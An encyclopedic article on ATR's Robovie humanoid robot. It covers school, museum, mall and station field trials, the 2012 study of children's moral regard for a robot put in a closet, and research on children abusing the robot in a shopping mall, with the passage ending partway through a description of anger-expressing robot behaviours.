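# Robovie: ATR's social robot and children's moral regard for machines

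## The robot and its field trials in schools, a museum, malls and a station

Robovie is a series of humanoid robots that ATR, a private research institute between Kyoto, Osaka and Nara, has built since the late 1990s. Hiroshi Ishiguro, Takayuki Kanda and their colleagues designed it as a social robot, one that interacts with people through speech, gesture and gaze. They tested it with the public in two elementary schools, a science museum, a shopping mall and a railway station. Outside robotics, Robovie is better known for a 2012 experiment in which about half of 90 American children thought it wrong to shut the robot in a closet, and for the children in a Japanese mall who hit it. How to interpret the children's behavior in either case depends partly on how the robot looked and moved, what it could do unaided, and what a hidden operator was doing for it.

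### ATR and the design of the robot

The Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) opened in 1986 as a stock company. This was an awkward form for basic research, but the public body that was to invest in ATR required it. That investment scheme ended in fiscal 2000, and ATR has since relied largely on competitive grants. In its own history, ATR dates the first Robovie to 1998 and describes the series as robots to assist people in daily life. In 2005 it founded ATR-Robotics to sell the robot. The company has traded as ATR Creative since 2012.

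The research papers focus mainly on communication. Kanda, Ishiguro and colleagues (2002), in *Development and evaluation of an interactive humanoid robot "Robovie"*, presented the project as a collaboration between robotics and cognitive science that aimed to build a robot that would take part in human society as a partner. The engineers built a sufficiently expressive body and used psychological experiments to decide how the robot should use it. According to Ishiguro, Ono and colleagues (2001), in *Robovie*, the design drew on two findings from those experiments, that bodily expression matters for communication and that people understand a robot's utterances better when the robot appears to act on its own. The Control Systems Technology Group's *Robovie*, a university group's digest of the 2001 paper, describes this kind of test. The robot explained a route to a person, using different gestures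 on different occasions, and the researchers looked at whether the person also gestured and how well they understood.

The standard Robovie has a head, two arms and a wheeled base. It is 120 cm tall. Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues say in their 2007 book chapter, *Communication Robots in Real Environments*, that they chose this height so as not to scare children. Each arm has four degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), the neck has three, and the eyes also move. *Development and Evaluation of Interactive Humanoid Robots*, the Control Systems Technology Group's summary of a 2004 ATR paper, lists 16 skin sensors over the body, ten touch sensors around the base, two microphones and a camera that sees in all directions. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance.

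Much of this equipment is there to show people what the robot is responding to. If someone touches Robovie while it is talking, it looks at the spot to show that it detected the touch, and keeps talking. It also points when it gives directions.

Robovie's software is simpler than its behaviour suggests. Kanda and Ishiguro describe it in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Robot Companions* (2005), published by SSAISB, the British society for artificial intelligence. The software is built from "situated modules", each of which handles one exchange and has three parts. In the handshake module, the first part checks that a person is standing in front of the robot, the second makes the robot say "Let's shake hands" and hold out its hand, and the third waits for a touch on the hand. "Episode rules" then pick the next module from the record of what has just happened. One rule starts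 a song after a successful greeting, and another stops the robot from repeating a song to a child who has recently heard it. The team wrote 100 behaviours for the schools. Seventy were exchanges such as hugging, greeting and rock-paper-scissors, twenty were idle movements such as scratching the head, and ten moved the robot around. Robovie could say more than 300 sentences but recognise only about 50 words.

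Robovie also needed help to identify the people it was talking to. Children in the school trials wore nameplates containing radio tags, which a reader on the robot detected, so it could greet them by name without recognising their faces. The software treated the nearest child within 1.2 metres as the conversation partner and any others in range as onlookers, and kept a separate history for each child.

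Several robots share the name Robovie. The one at the railway station rode on a commercial wheeled base and weighed 40 kg. Robovie-M is 29 cm tall, walks on two legs and can do a handstand. It had no voice until the researchers connected it to a computer and loudspeakers. A later model, robovie-mR2, sits on a desk.

### Hidden operators, and two moral questions

Researchers often study how people would respond to a robot that nobody can yet build, usually through Wizard-of-Oz control. A hidden person operates the robot while the participant is led to think it acts by itself. The participant's reactions are real, but they are to a robot that relies on a human's understanding of speech. The 2012 experiment used this method. The field trials ranged from robots that ran on their own software to robots whose harder tasks were handled by an operator, so interpreting each trial requires knowing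 how much the robot did by itself.

An entity has *moral standing* if others can wrong it, so that its treatment matters for its own sake. Someone who kicks a vending machine may wrong its owner, but hardly the machine. An entity has *moral accountability* if others can reasonably blame it for what it does. A newborn baby has moral standing but not moral accountability, since people can wrong a baby but would be foolish to blame one. Similarly, a child could think that nobody should hit Robovie without thinking that Robovie ought to apologise for a mistake, or the reverse.

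### Two weeks of English in a school corridor

The first school trial took place at an elementary school affiliated with Wakayama University. Kanda's team put two identical Robovies in an open corridor near the classrooms and let the children play with them during recess for nine school days. The participants were first graders and 109 sixth graders aged 11 or 12. The robots spoke English, and the team hoped that wanting to play with them would give children a reason to learn some.

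On the first day the children crowded around the robots, pushing for a place in front and shouting at them. For the rest of that week some children were nearly always with the robots, but the crowds were smaller and the exchanges calmer. Fewer children came in the second week, and towards the end the robots were alone for half of each day's session. The children who still came played much as before, but less often.

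The researchers blamed the first impression the robots made. A humanoid robot was so novel that children expected better conversation than it could manage, and it could not cope with a crowd of excited children. Speech recognition and image processing also worked less well in the school than in the laboratory, though the touch sensors still worked well. These two robots also had no way to offer a returning child something new.

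The researchers measured the children's English with a listening test on six phrases from the robots' repertoire, including "Hello", "Shake hands please" and "This is the way I wash my face". The children took it before the trial, after one week and after two. Their scores rose significantly in statistical terms, but Kanda and Ishiguro report in their SSAISB paper that the rate of correct answers rose by under 10%. Children who already knew some of the phrases had little room to improve. After the researchers adjusted for this, time with the robots affected scores in the second week (p = .02, a modest effect) but not in the first. So the children who learned were mostly those who kept coming after the others had lost interest.

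That does not quite show that the robots taught them. Nobody assigned the children to long or short visits, and those who were still talking to an English-speaking robot in the second week may have been keener on English or on robots. First graders spent 63% of their time with the robot in the company of friends, and sixth graders 72%, but having friends there does not seem to have affected how much they learned.

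### Two months in one classroom

In the next school trial, which Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007) describe in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction*, the team tried to hold the children's interest by applying three principles of behaviour design. This time a single Robovie stood in a fifth-grade classroom, where 37 pupils aged 10 and 11 could play with it during the half-hour recess after lunch. The trial ran for nine weeks and included 32 school days.

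The first device was to call children by name as they came near. The second, which the team called pseudo-learning, was to show a newcomer at most ten behaviours and release more as that child spent more time with the robot, until all 100 were available after 180 minutes. To the child, the robot seemed to be learning from their time together. The third device was a stock of personal remarks, which the researchers described as confiding. The robot would tell a child that it liked chattering after 120 minutes together, that it disliked the cold after 180, that it liked the class teacher after 420, and that it liked the Hanshin Tigers, a baseball team, after 540. Since the trial included at most 960 minutes of recess, only a child who spent more than half of it with Robovie could hear about the baseball directly.

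Someone was nearly always with the robot in the first two weeks. From the third week to the seventh, about ten children came each day, a little over a quarter of the class, and not all of them played. The number fell gradually over those weeks but rose when it rained, because the children who usually played outside had to stay in.

The remarks became popular from the fourth week. One girl told a friend that the robot would tell you a secret if you played with it for long enough. Another child asked it for its secret. When a third child asked and was told nothing, a classmate who had played with it long enough shared the secret they had heard. By the end, the children were writing a list of the secrets on the blackboard. The robot told a secret simply when a counter passed a threshold, but the children treated it as something a person tells friends, and some made an effort to earn one. They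 also liked covering the robot's eye to make it brush the obstacle away and say "I can't see".

At the start of the eighth week, the teacher told the class that Robovie would be leaving. More children gathered around it after that, but the number who played with it did not rise; many came to watch for a while. The researchers called this phase "Sorrow for parting", but the attendance figures do not show whether the children felt sorrow or came simply because they knew the robot would soon be gone.

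Kanda and his co-authors concluded that the robot kept up its interaction with many of the children for two months and "seemed to have established friendly relationships with them". The first claim is reasonably well supported, at least for the ten or so children who came in the middle weeks. It is less clear how much the three new behaviours contributed. Comparing the two trials suggests that they helped, but doesn't isolate their effect, because the trials also differed in the children's age, the language, the task and the robot's location. Children can visit a robot in their own classroom more easily than one in a corridor.

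The robot was also collecting information about the children. From the tags it estimated who was friends with whom, on the assumption that friends turn up together. If T(A) is the time that child A spent at the robot and T(A,B) the time that A and B spent there together, the software counted A as a friend of B whenever

T(A,B) / T(A) > a set threshold.

The measure runs in one direction, so A could count as B's friend without B counting as A's. It excludes moments when too many children crowded round. The class had 1,332 ordered pairs of children, and a questionnaire identified 212 friendships among them, so a random guess would be right 15.9% of the time. With a strict threshold, the software found 10% of the friendships and was right in nearly 80% of its guesses; with a looser one, it found 30% and was right in nearly 40%. The SSAISB paper raises the possibility of a robot that reports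 bullying to the teacher, but says that estimating bad relationships would require more thought about ethics.

Both of these school robots ran on their own software. In a later ATR study in school science lessons, operators controlled Robovie remotely so that it could answer any science question the children asked. The class as a whole did not become more curious about science, though individual children who asked the robot questions did.

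### The museum guide

For two months, the team ran two Robovies and two Robovie-Ms among 75 exhibits on the fourth floor of the Osaka Science Museum. One Robovie moved about, played with visitors and led them to exhibits. The other stood with a Robovie-M, and they talked about the exhibits for visitors to overhear. The remaining Robovie-M said goodbye at the exit. The robots ran autonomously, with information from a central server. The server used 20 tag readers, two of them on the Robovies, and a set of ceiling cameras to track where the robots were and which exhibits a tagged visitor had been near. A robot could then remark, for example, that Yamada-san had missed the magnetism exhibit and should try it.

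Of 91,107 visitors in that period, 11,927 wore tags. Shiomi and colleagues report that almost all visitors rated the robots highly, but they based this on 2,891 questionnaires, about one for every four tags, from people who had chosen to visit a science museum and signed up to meet a robot. The team's observations on the museum floor are more informative. Children hugged the robot, copied its exercises, and followed it to a telescope, one of the duller exhibits, which they then used. Advice based on visitors' movements made little impression on them, but hearing their own names did, and they held up their nameplates to the robots as if competing to be called. Visitors often walked away as soon as the robot had said their name.

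### The shopping mall guide

Kanda's team ran the robot as a guide in a shopping mall for 25 days. It gave directions, recommended shops and used tags to recognize returning customers, whom it greeted as acquaintances. The robot produced its speech and gestures by itself, but it needed a human operator to handle anything unexpected and to replace speech recognition, which did not work in the noisy mall. It met about 100 groups of customers a day. Of 235 people who took part in the survey, 63 had gone shopping because of something the robot told them.

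### The train station

The station trial measured how work was divided between the robot and a human operator. *A semi-autonomous communication robot* (2008) introduced the idea of a robot that works alone until it detects a situation it cannot handle, then calls an operator. Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues give the full figures in *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (2011). For six days, a Robovie stood at the foot of a stairway in a terminal station and offered directions to 38 nearby places. Sensors under a four-by-eight-metre area of floor detected where people were. The robot approached people, greeted them, offered a handshake and pointed the way. It also had games for children. It worked alone in some time slots and could call the operator in others. It might call, for instance, when it had offered directions twice and heard no answer, or when it had gone through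 more than ten behaviours without getting to directions. The operator then listened through the robot's microphone and chose its next behaviour from a menu.

The robot gave correct directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors when it worked alone and to 68.1% of 91 when an operator was on call. The main reason for the gap was poor speech recognition. The recogniser had scored above 90% in laboratory noise, but in the station it got 334 of 1,571 utterances right, or 21.3%. Children shouted, other people spoke too softly, and many said things the language model did not contain.

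The operator was in control for 11,527 seconds, which Shiomi and colleagues give as 25% of the experiment. That is correct for the 45,900 seconds the robot was on duty, but it was idle for more than half of that time. The operator was in control for 57% of the 20,078 seconds it spent dealing with visitors. So the software could monitor an empty floor and start a conversation, but a person controlled the robot for most of the talking. Help also tended to come late. Visitors needed the operator on 85 occasions, and the robot called within ten seconds on only 32 of them, though it called before the visitor left on 72. Most of the remaining failures were people who had given up waiting.

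Many visitors asked for directions they did not need, such as the way to vending machines a few metres away, to see whether the robot could answer. Some asked for one route after another. Children often stood silently in front of it for more than ten seconds, and in the time slots with an operator, that silence alone could bring in the operator. Visitors rated the robot as more natural and more understanding in those slots than in the ones without an operator, and no less safe.

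The team did not tell people who met the robot about its operator. They doubted that telling them would have changed much, and cited an experiment by Yamaoka and others in which two-thirds of the participants felt they were interacting with the robot itself even after being told that a person might be operating it. Knowing about the operator did not spoil the participants' enjoyment, though it did affect how intelligent they thought the robot was.

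## The closet study of 2012

In the school and mall trials, nobody asked the children whether it was possible to wrong Robovie. Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington in Seattle, put that question to 90 American children with Kanda, Ishiguro and five others. Earlier studies of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, had given inconsistent answers. People granted it moral standing in 12% of the postings in an online AIBO forum, while 76% of the children in a later interview study did so. The group's 2012 paper, *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, attributes part of this inconsistency to the questions, since a child might object to throwing AIBO in the garbage for the same reason they would object to throwing away an expensive computer.

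### Fifteen minutes with Robovie

The team recruited 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, through a university pool of child volunteers. Half were girls, and most were white. The team kept Robovie under Wizard-of-Oz control throughout, partly to give every child nearly the same session.

Robovie greeted the child by name and offered its hand, which 97% of the children shook. It then took the child to an aquarium, talked about the coral, and asked the child to point to a particular piece, which every child did. The experimenter disagreed with Robovie about where the coral came from, and then conceded that the robot was right. On the way to a map, Robovie talked about its interest in coral, which it said had begun in Japan, and asked the child to move a large plastic ball out of its path. All the children moved it, and one said, "My pleasure!"

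At a table, the experimenter said she had forgotten her clipboard and left the child alone with Robovie. Robovie was silent at first, then made small talk and, as scripted, mistakenly complimented the child on their "orange" shoes. It then apologised and explained that it did not see colours well. Only 42% of the children corrected it. When the interviewer later asked the others why they had kept quiet, 37% mentioned politeness or awkwardness. One child explained that they had only just met and a correction might have embarrassed him.

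The experimenter came back for a game of "I Spy", in which one player gives clues about an object in the room and the other guesses. Robovie gave the clues first. It said the game had been fun and asked for a hug, and 94% of the children hugged it. In the next round, when it was the child's turn to give clues, a second experimenter walked in, said it was time for the interview, and told Robovie to go into the closet because "We aren't in need of you anymore."

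Robovie replied that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. "You're just a robot," said the experimenter. "It doesn't matter to you." Robovie said that it did matter, that the remark had hurt its feelings, and that it wanted to keep playing. The experimenter led it away by the arm. At the closet, Robovie said it was scared. It said it was dark in there and it would be all by itself, and it asked again not to go in.

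Almost no child spoke up. More than half (58%) looked at the first experimenter, but the researchers recorded a brief verbal response from only 1% of the children and a longer one from 3%, and these responses included exclamations such as "Woah!" One child told Robovie that it could still guess in the time it had left. There is good reason not to read much into the silence by itself, since the children were guests in a laboratory and the argument was between the robot and an adult. But because of it, the evidence for their moral concern comes almost entirely from what they said afterwards.

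### What the children said in the interview

The first experimenter interviewed each child for 50 minutes, sometimes pressing for clearer reasons. The transcripts came to about 1,800 pages. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2010) explain in *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* that they developed their categories from half of the material and then applied them to all of it. A second coder coded the data for 24 of the children and mostly agreed with the first.

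Near the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. 81% of the children said no, although the other child was right. The authors consider this a strict test because agreeing with such a suggestion is easier than rejecting it.

The table gives the percentage of children at each age who gave the answer shown.

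| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Not all right to put it in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Not all right to stop its turn in the game | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
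| Robovie should have the vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| Robovie should be paid for its work | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Not all right for aliens to crush it | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

For comparison, the interviewer also asked about putting a person in the closet in a similar situation, and about a broom. Nearly all the children (98%) objected in the case of the person, about half in the case of Robovie, and none in the case of the broom. Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. The researchers speculated that such robots might form a new category of being.

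More children objected to stopping Robovie's turn than to putting it in the closet. But the interruption had also ended the child's game, so some may have been objecting partly for their own sake.

### The "alien" questions

Ownership complicates questions about how to treat a robot. A child might object to crushing Robovie because the laboratory would lose an expensive machine, or might accept selling it because people often sell machines. To avoid this problem, the researchers told a story in which aliens come to an Earth that has no people, only robots like Robovie. The aliens leave Robovie in a warehouse for a few years, make it their servant, and then sell it to other aliens. In another version of the ending, they crush it in a machine like a car crusher and recycle the material.

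Far more children objected once the owners were gone. Only 11% had said that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% objected when the aliens sold it. The same share, 72%, objected to the warehouse and to the servant's job, and 79% objected to the crusher.

The researchers designed these questions to test whether children give robots a moral standing that does not depend on people. The answers suggest that many do, but the wording changed along with the owner. The interviewer asked whether a person *can* sell Robovie, which a child could take as a question about the law, but whether it was *all right* for the aliens to do so. Children may also have disapproved of the aliens for taking whatever they found on another planet. And a child who thinks it wasteful to crush a working machine will think so whether or not anyone owns it, a problem the researchers had also seen in the AIBO studies.

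### The moral-domain test

A child can call an act wrong without judging it immoral. Eating with one's fingers, for example, may be bad manners in one country and acceptable in another. Following the psychologist Elliot Turiel, Kahn and colleagues therefore set three conditions for counting a judgement as moral. The child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, say that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time (the interviewer suggested New Guinea), and give a reason based on Robovie's welfare or fairness to it.

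For example, a child passes if they say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong because Robovie was scared, and that it would also be wrong in New Guinea. A child fails if they give the same reason but think that people in New Guinea may do as they like with their robots, or if they think it was wrong because the robot might break.

Of the 90 children, 54% said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, 44% gave a moral reason and 47% applied the judgement to other countries. Only 31% did all three. For a person, 98% said it would be wrong, but only 74% met all three conditions. Compared with that 74%, the children were about two-fifths as likely to make a full moral judgement on Robovie's behalf as on a person's.

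Welfare made up 50% of their justifications about Robovie and 55% of those about a person. Fairness made up 35% for Robovie but only 10% for a person, perhaps because Robovie had just told them it was being treated unfairly.

### Differences by age

The study's overall measure, the Moral Other Scale, was the number of moral questions, out of 14, that each child answered in Robovie's favour. Six of the questions were about the closet and the game, four about ownership, voting and pay, and four about the aliens. The 9- and 12-year-olds averaged 8.59 and the 15-year-olds 5.60, a statistically significant difference (p = .003). The two younger groups did not differ significantly. The 15-year-olds' scores also varied more, so they seem to have disagreed among themselves rather than all taking a middle position.

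The authors then grouped children who had given similar answers about Robovie's mind, its social qualities and its moral standing. Four clusters emerged:

- 29 children scored high on all three.
- 28 scored high on mind and social qualities, and moderately on moral standing.
- 25 had moderate to low scores throughout.
- 8 scored high on moral standing but moderate to low on the other two.

Almost half of the 15-year-olds (14 of 30) were in the third cluster, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. The last cluster is small but odd, because these children defended the robot even though they didn't think it had much of a mind.

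Kahn and colleagues warn against concluding that children simply grow out of such ideas. They write that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral other. Whether that is true depends on which answers one counts. Most 15-year-olds called Robovie intelligent, said that it could be their friend, and objected to stopping its turn. But only 43% thought that it had feelings, only 37% objected to putting it in the closet, and their average on the moral scale was 40% of the maximum. Only 12 of the 30 belonged to the first two clusters, which combined high scores for mind and social qualities with at least a moderate score for moral standing. Most of the 15-year-olds therefore gave some answers of each kind, but the clusters give little reason to think that the same children made up each majority.

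The study also included no adults, so it cannot show whether moral concern for Robovie keeps falling after 15 or recovers. The researchers raise the possibility that adolescents are the most sceptical age group.

### Were the children pretending?

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, had already suggested a different interpretation in *Talking as if* (2008), that people could talk to robots as they do to characters, by which he meant moving depictions of people. Someone watching *Hamlet* can be upset when Ophelia drowns without worrying about the actress. A child might say in the same spirit that Robovie was scared. Severson and Carlson (2010) point out in *Behaving as or behaving as if?* that Clark means deliberate pretence, in which people know they are acting as if the robot were a social being.

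Kahn and colleagues answered that the children mostly kept to their views for over an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them, and that what the children did with Robovie agreed with what they said about it. These answers don't seem logically decisive to me, since a consistent pretender would do the same, and theatregoers stay involved in a play for longer than an hour.

The third answer is better because it comes from asking children directly. Rachel Severson, who co-wrote the study, had tested 7- and 10-year-olds with Pleo, a 15-inch robot dinosaur. According to the public radio station KNKX (2013), Pleo nuzzles people, follows their movements and sometimes curls up and falls asleep. When a child said Pleo could feel, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. She asked the same about other things, including a stuffed dog. Children admitted to pretending about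 the stuffed dog, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo were not pretending. However, these children were younger than most of Kahn's, and Pleo does not talk.

In a later experiment, Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), in *Children's Understanding of Robots*, gave 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9 both a Pleo robot and a puppet to play with. The children spent 39% of their time with the puppet making it move or act, but only 7% of their time with Pleo. They spent 23% of their time with Pleo trying to get a response. The researchers concluded that the children were not simply pretending with the robot. But Pleo moves by itself, so a child could pretend it was alive without having to animate it like a puppet.

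Sweezy (2025), in *Make-Believe and Machine Minds*, asked 45 children aged 3 to 5 about the mind of a robot, a doll or another child, then asked again, offering a prize for saying what they really believed. The prize did not change their answers, which counts against pretence. But the evidence is weaker because the prize did not change answers about the doll either, where one would most expect some pretending.

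Clark returned to the closet study 15 years after his talk. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that the name "Robovie" was ambiguous in the interview. It could mean the machine, the machine as a depiction, or the character depicted. A child who thinks of the character will say that Robovie has feelings, and the same child, thinking of the machine, will say that a person can sell it. This would explain how 60% could grant feelings when, by their count, 89% allowed the sale. (The 89% is probably a little too high, because it takes in everyone who did not clearly say no, including the undecided.)

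A simpler explanation is that the children may have seen Robovie as a real social being with limited moral standing. Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in *The second-order problem of other minds*, observe that people buy and sell pets without regarding them as depictions. They add that concern for a robot's own welfare, as opposed to worry about property, would suggest that people see it as a real agent. Many of the children in Kahn's study expressed that concern, but audiences also care about Ophelia for her own sake, so the children's concern fits Clark's view as well. Answers to Severson's question remain the most direct evidence, but nobody asked the children who met Robovie that question.

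### A robot that argues its own case

Another problem is that the script gave the children moral reasons they could repeat. Robovie told them that it was being treated unfairly, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared. The interviewer then asked whether the treatment was all right, and accepted fairness and welfare as moral reasons. She also repeated Robovie's complaint about the game and asked whether the child agreed, and 88% did. The researchers chose these claims on purpose, because fairness and welfare are central to moral theory. But a child who repeated what the robot had just said may have trusted it, or only remembered its words.

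The study cannot separate the effect of Robovie's protests from that of the friendly quarter of an hour before them, or of the robot's human shape. A comparison group in which Robovie went into the closet without protesting could have shown how many children still objected. The researchers compared the robot only with a broom, which had neither protested nor talked to the children, played with them or hugged them.

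Robovie's protests do not fully explain the children's judgments. Most of the children objected to crushing the robot, though it never mentioned crushing. And 46% did not condemn putting it in the closet even after hearing it plead, so its pleading was clearly not enough to persuade them. They had also heard an adult say that it was just a robot.

### Which kind of robot to build

Kahn and colleagues end with a problem for designers. They imagine a robot that looks after an eight-year-old boy every day after school. If it fetches his water and plays whatever game he chooses, he may get used to ordering a companion about and miss out on the give and take through which children learn to treat each other fairly. He may then treat people the same way. They think it would be optimistic to assume he won't, and they cite research that documented a harmful carry-over from violent television and video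 games.

The alternative is a robot that stands up for itself, as Robovie did. But Robovie did so by claiming feelings and moral standing that the authors believe robots do not have and perhaps never can. They say they have no easy answer.

Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, oppose robots that make such claims. They think children can practise affection and moral reasoning with a robot much as they do with an imaginary companion, provided that its designers do not make it return affection as if it were a true friend. They also share the worry that a robot that never objects may encourage children to try out cruelty on it. A robot could meet both demands by refusing an order, or by stopping play with a child who hits it, without saying that it is hurt or afraid. Kahn and colleagues did not try this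 with Robovie, whose refusals always came with a claim about fairness or its feelings.

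## Children who blocked and hit Robovie in a shopping mall

The children in Kahn's study met Robovie one at a time in a laboratory, but children in Osaka's ATC shopping mall came across it in groups, often with no parent nearby. Some of them blocked its way, insulted it and hit it. Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and two colleagues described this behaviour in 2015, after a Robovie 2 had patrolled the mall.

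IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, an article by the robot ethics researcher Kate Darling, describes the patrol. When someone stood in the robot's path, it politely asked them to step aside. If they didn't move, it went the other way. Customers had gone up to the earlier mall guide for directions, but this robot moved around the mall, so children could block its way. All the persistent trouble came from children. One called the robot an idiot eight times. Others kicked, punched and shook it, and a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

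The researchers called this *robot abuse*, meaning persistent obstruction, insults or violence directed at a robot. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes a fuller definition from a companion paper. Under that definition, verbal or behavioural offences are abuse only if they are frequently repeated and infringe either the robot's role or its human-like characteristics. Blocking a patrol robot infringes its role, and bending its arm or head, as some children did, infringes its human-like characteristics. A child could abuse Robovie in this sense even if Robovie had no moral standing.

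### When abuse was likely

Brščić and his co-authors classed 19 of 185 interactions with the robot as abusive. These lasted 238 seconds on average, compared with 40 seconds for the rest, partly because obstruction had to be persistent to count as abuse. More other children were around during abusive interactions (4.9 on average, against 2.1), and parents were present in only 21% of them, compared with 55% of the others.

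From these observations the team built a logistic model, a standard way of turning several measurements into a probability. If *n* is the number of other children present and *t* is the length of the interaction so far in seconds, the probability of abuse is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(3.084 − 0.5935n − 0.003218t)).

For a child who has been with the robot for 30 seconds alongside three other children, the exponent is 3.084 − 1.781 − 0.097, or about 1.21, and the probability of abuse is 0.23. For a child with one companion after 200 seconds, it is 0.136. Company matters much more than time in this model, since each additional child multiplies the odds of abuse by about 1.8, roughly the effect of three more minutes.

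The paper's worked example mistakenly gives a probability of 0.048 for two children at 30 seconds. The formula produces that number when *n* is 0, for a child alone. With one other child, it gives 0.084.

### Moving towards adults

The robot used the model to leave before abuse started. A simulator of pedestrian behaviour projected how the people around it would move, and the model estimated the chance of abuse in the situations that would result. When the risk was high, the robot headed for parents or a busier part of the mall, to be close to an adult who might step in. It told children from adults by height, with the dividing line at 1.4 metres. A person operated the robot remotely during the study, according to IEEE Spectrum, but the escape method was an algorithm.

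The team then tried the method on real visitors. Without it, 7 of 31 children (23%) abused the robot, compared with 1 of 26 (4%) when it was used. The team reported a chi-squared test with p below .05, but the counts are small for that test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.06. Both tests also assume that each child acted independently, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the number of other children is the main risk. The result is promising, but it would have changed if a few children had behaved differently.

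Escaping also interrupts the robot's task, as Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*. A patrol robot that leaves whenever unaccompanied children gather avoids being hit, but the children have still stopped it from patrolling.

### What the children said about it

To find out why children did this, Tatsuya Nomura, Kanda and their colleagues interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot in the mall. They defined serious abuse as physical contact such as kicking or punching. Over 13 days they obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged 5 to 9. They published a short version in 2015 and the full study in 2016.

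Most of the children said they had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed it. Some mentioned pressure from other children. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% called the robot human-like and 13% called it machine-like, or 17 and 3 of the 23 children. About half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing to it.

It is less clear what the children meant by that last answer. The article says that half of them believed their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot, while the 2016 abstract says only that about half believed it could perceive the abuse. A child could think that Robovie noticed a kick without thinking that the kick hurt. If the article is right, around a dozen children hurt something they believed could suffer. If they believed only that Robovie could perceive the abuse, they may have been doing something closer to teasing.

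The researchers did not interview a comparison group of children who had left the robot alone. Perhaps three-quarters of those children would also have called it human-like, in which case that perception would not explain why some children hit it. The interviews do rule out the explanation that children abuse Robovie only when they take it for a mere machine. Its human-like behaviour may even encourage abuse by making children curious about its reactions, since a robot that turns its head and asks people to move is more interesting to provoke than an object that does not respond.

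Darling connects the findings with psychological research on cruelty to animals, and suggests that children may learn empathy for other beings as they get older. The interviews cannot test this, because the oldest child was 9. A simple rise with age is also hard to reconcile with the closet study, where the 15-year-olds showed less moral concern for Robovie than the 9-year-olds did. Adults attack robots too. Darling mentions hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that hitchhiked thousands of miles until vandals, apparently adults, wrecked it.

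### How abuse escalates

The interviews recorded children's reasons after the event. Sachie Yamada, a psychologist who had worked on them, then studied the sequence of events with Kanda and Kanako Tomita, first in a 2020 conference paper and then in a longer article, *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (2023). They began with nine children who had seriously abused the robot and followed each from the first encounter until the child left. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a qualitative method for comparing the different ways people reach the same outcome. They produced a four-stage model and identified "social guides" at each stage, which were things other children did that seemed to move a child further along.

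| Stage | What other people were doing |
|---|---|
| Approach | Other children were already there |
| Mild abuse | Another child was mildly abusing the robot |
| Physical abuse | Another child was physically abusing it |
| Severe abuse | Another child joined in, or others encouraged the child |

The team then checked the model against many more children. For the first three stages, they coded 12 hours of data on 522 children who came into the area. For the last stage, they used 40 hours of data that included 363 children who had physically abused the robot. Each of the five social guides (the final stage has two) was associated with the step it was supposed to encourage.

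Yamada and colleagues note that these are correlations. Two boys who both kick a robot may not have influenced each other, since friends who visit a mall together may already be alike, and both may have noticed that no parent was watching. The nine children described at the start were also selected because they all severely abused Robovie. Their histories show how a child can go from approaching the robot to severely abusing it, but not how often children who block it go any further.

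Still, the model fits what Brščić's team had found about the number of children present. When more children are around the robot, they have more chances to see someone else mistreat it without consequences. In a 2022 talk at ATR, *ロボットいじめのエスカレートモデル* ("An escalation model of robot bullying"), Yamada compared this escalation with bullying between people, which also tends to get worse gradually. She hoped the findings would lead to ways of intervening early. If the model is correct, the best time to intervene is when one child is blocking the robot and nobody has hit it yet.

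### Can a robot make children stop?

Brščić and his co-authors had already tried having the robot make polite, emotional and strongly worded requests, but none solved the problem. Nishiwaki and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which other researchers had a robot try to arouse pity, which tended to make matters worse. Those researchers had the impression that angry expressions helped, but their evidence was anecdotal, so Nishiwaki's team at Kyoto University decided to test anger in an experiment.

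They began by showing ten members of their laboratory videos of children abusing the robot in the mall, and asking how they would behave in its place if they were angry. The answers suggested three styles, which the team built into a Robovie-II:

- In *furious anger*, the robot turned from side to side, swung its arm as if to shake the person off, and spoke faster, louder and at a higher pitch. It said things like "Get out of the way, now!"
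- In *quiet anger*, it looked down, moved its arm as if swinging a clenched fist, and lowered its pitch.
- In *scolding anger*, it pointed at the person and lectured them. The team deliberately made the language a little too difficult for children, because earlier research had suggested that people are less likely to abuse a robot that seems intelligent.

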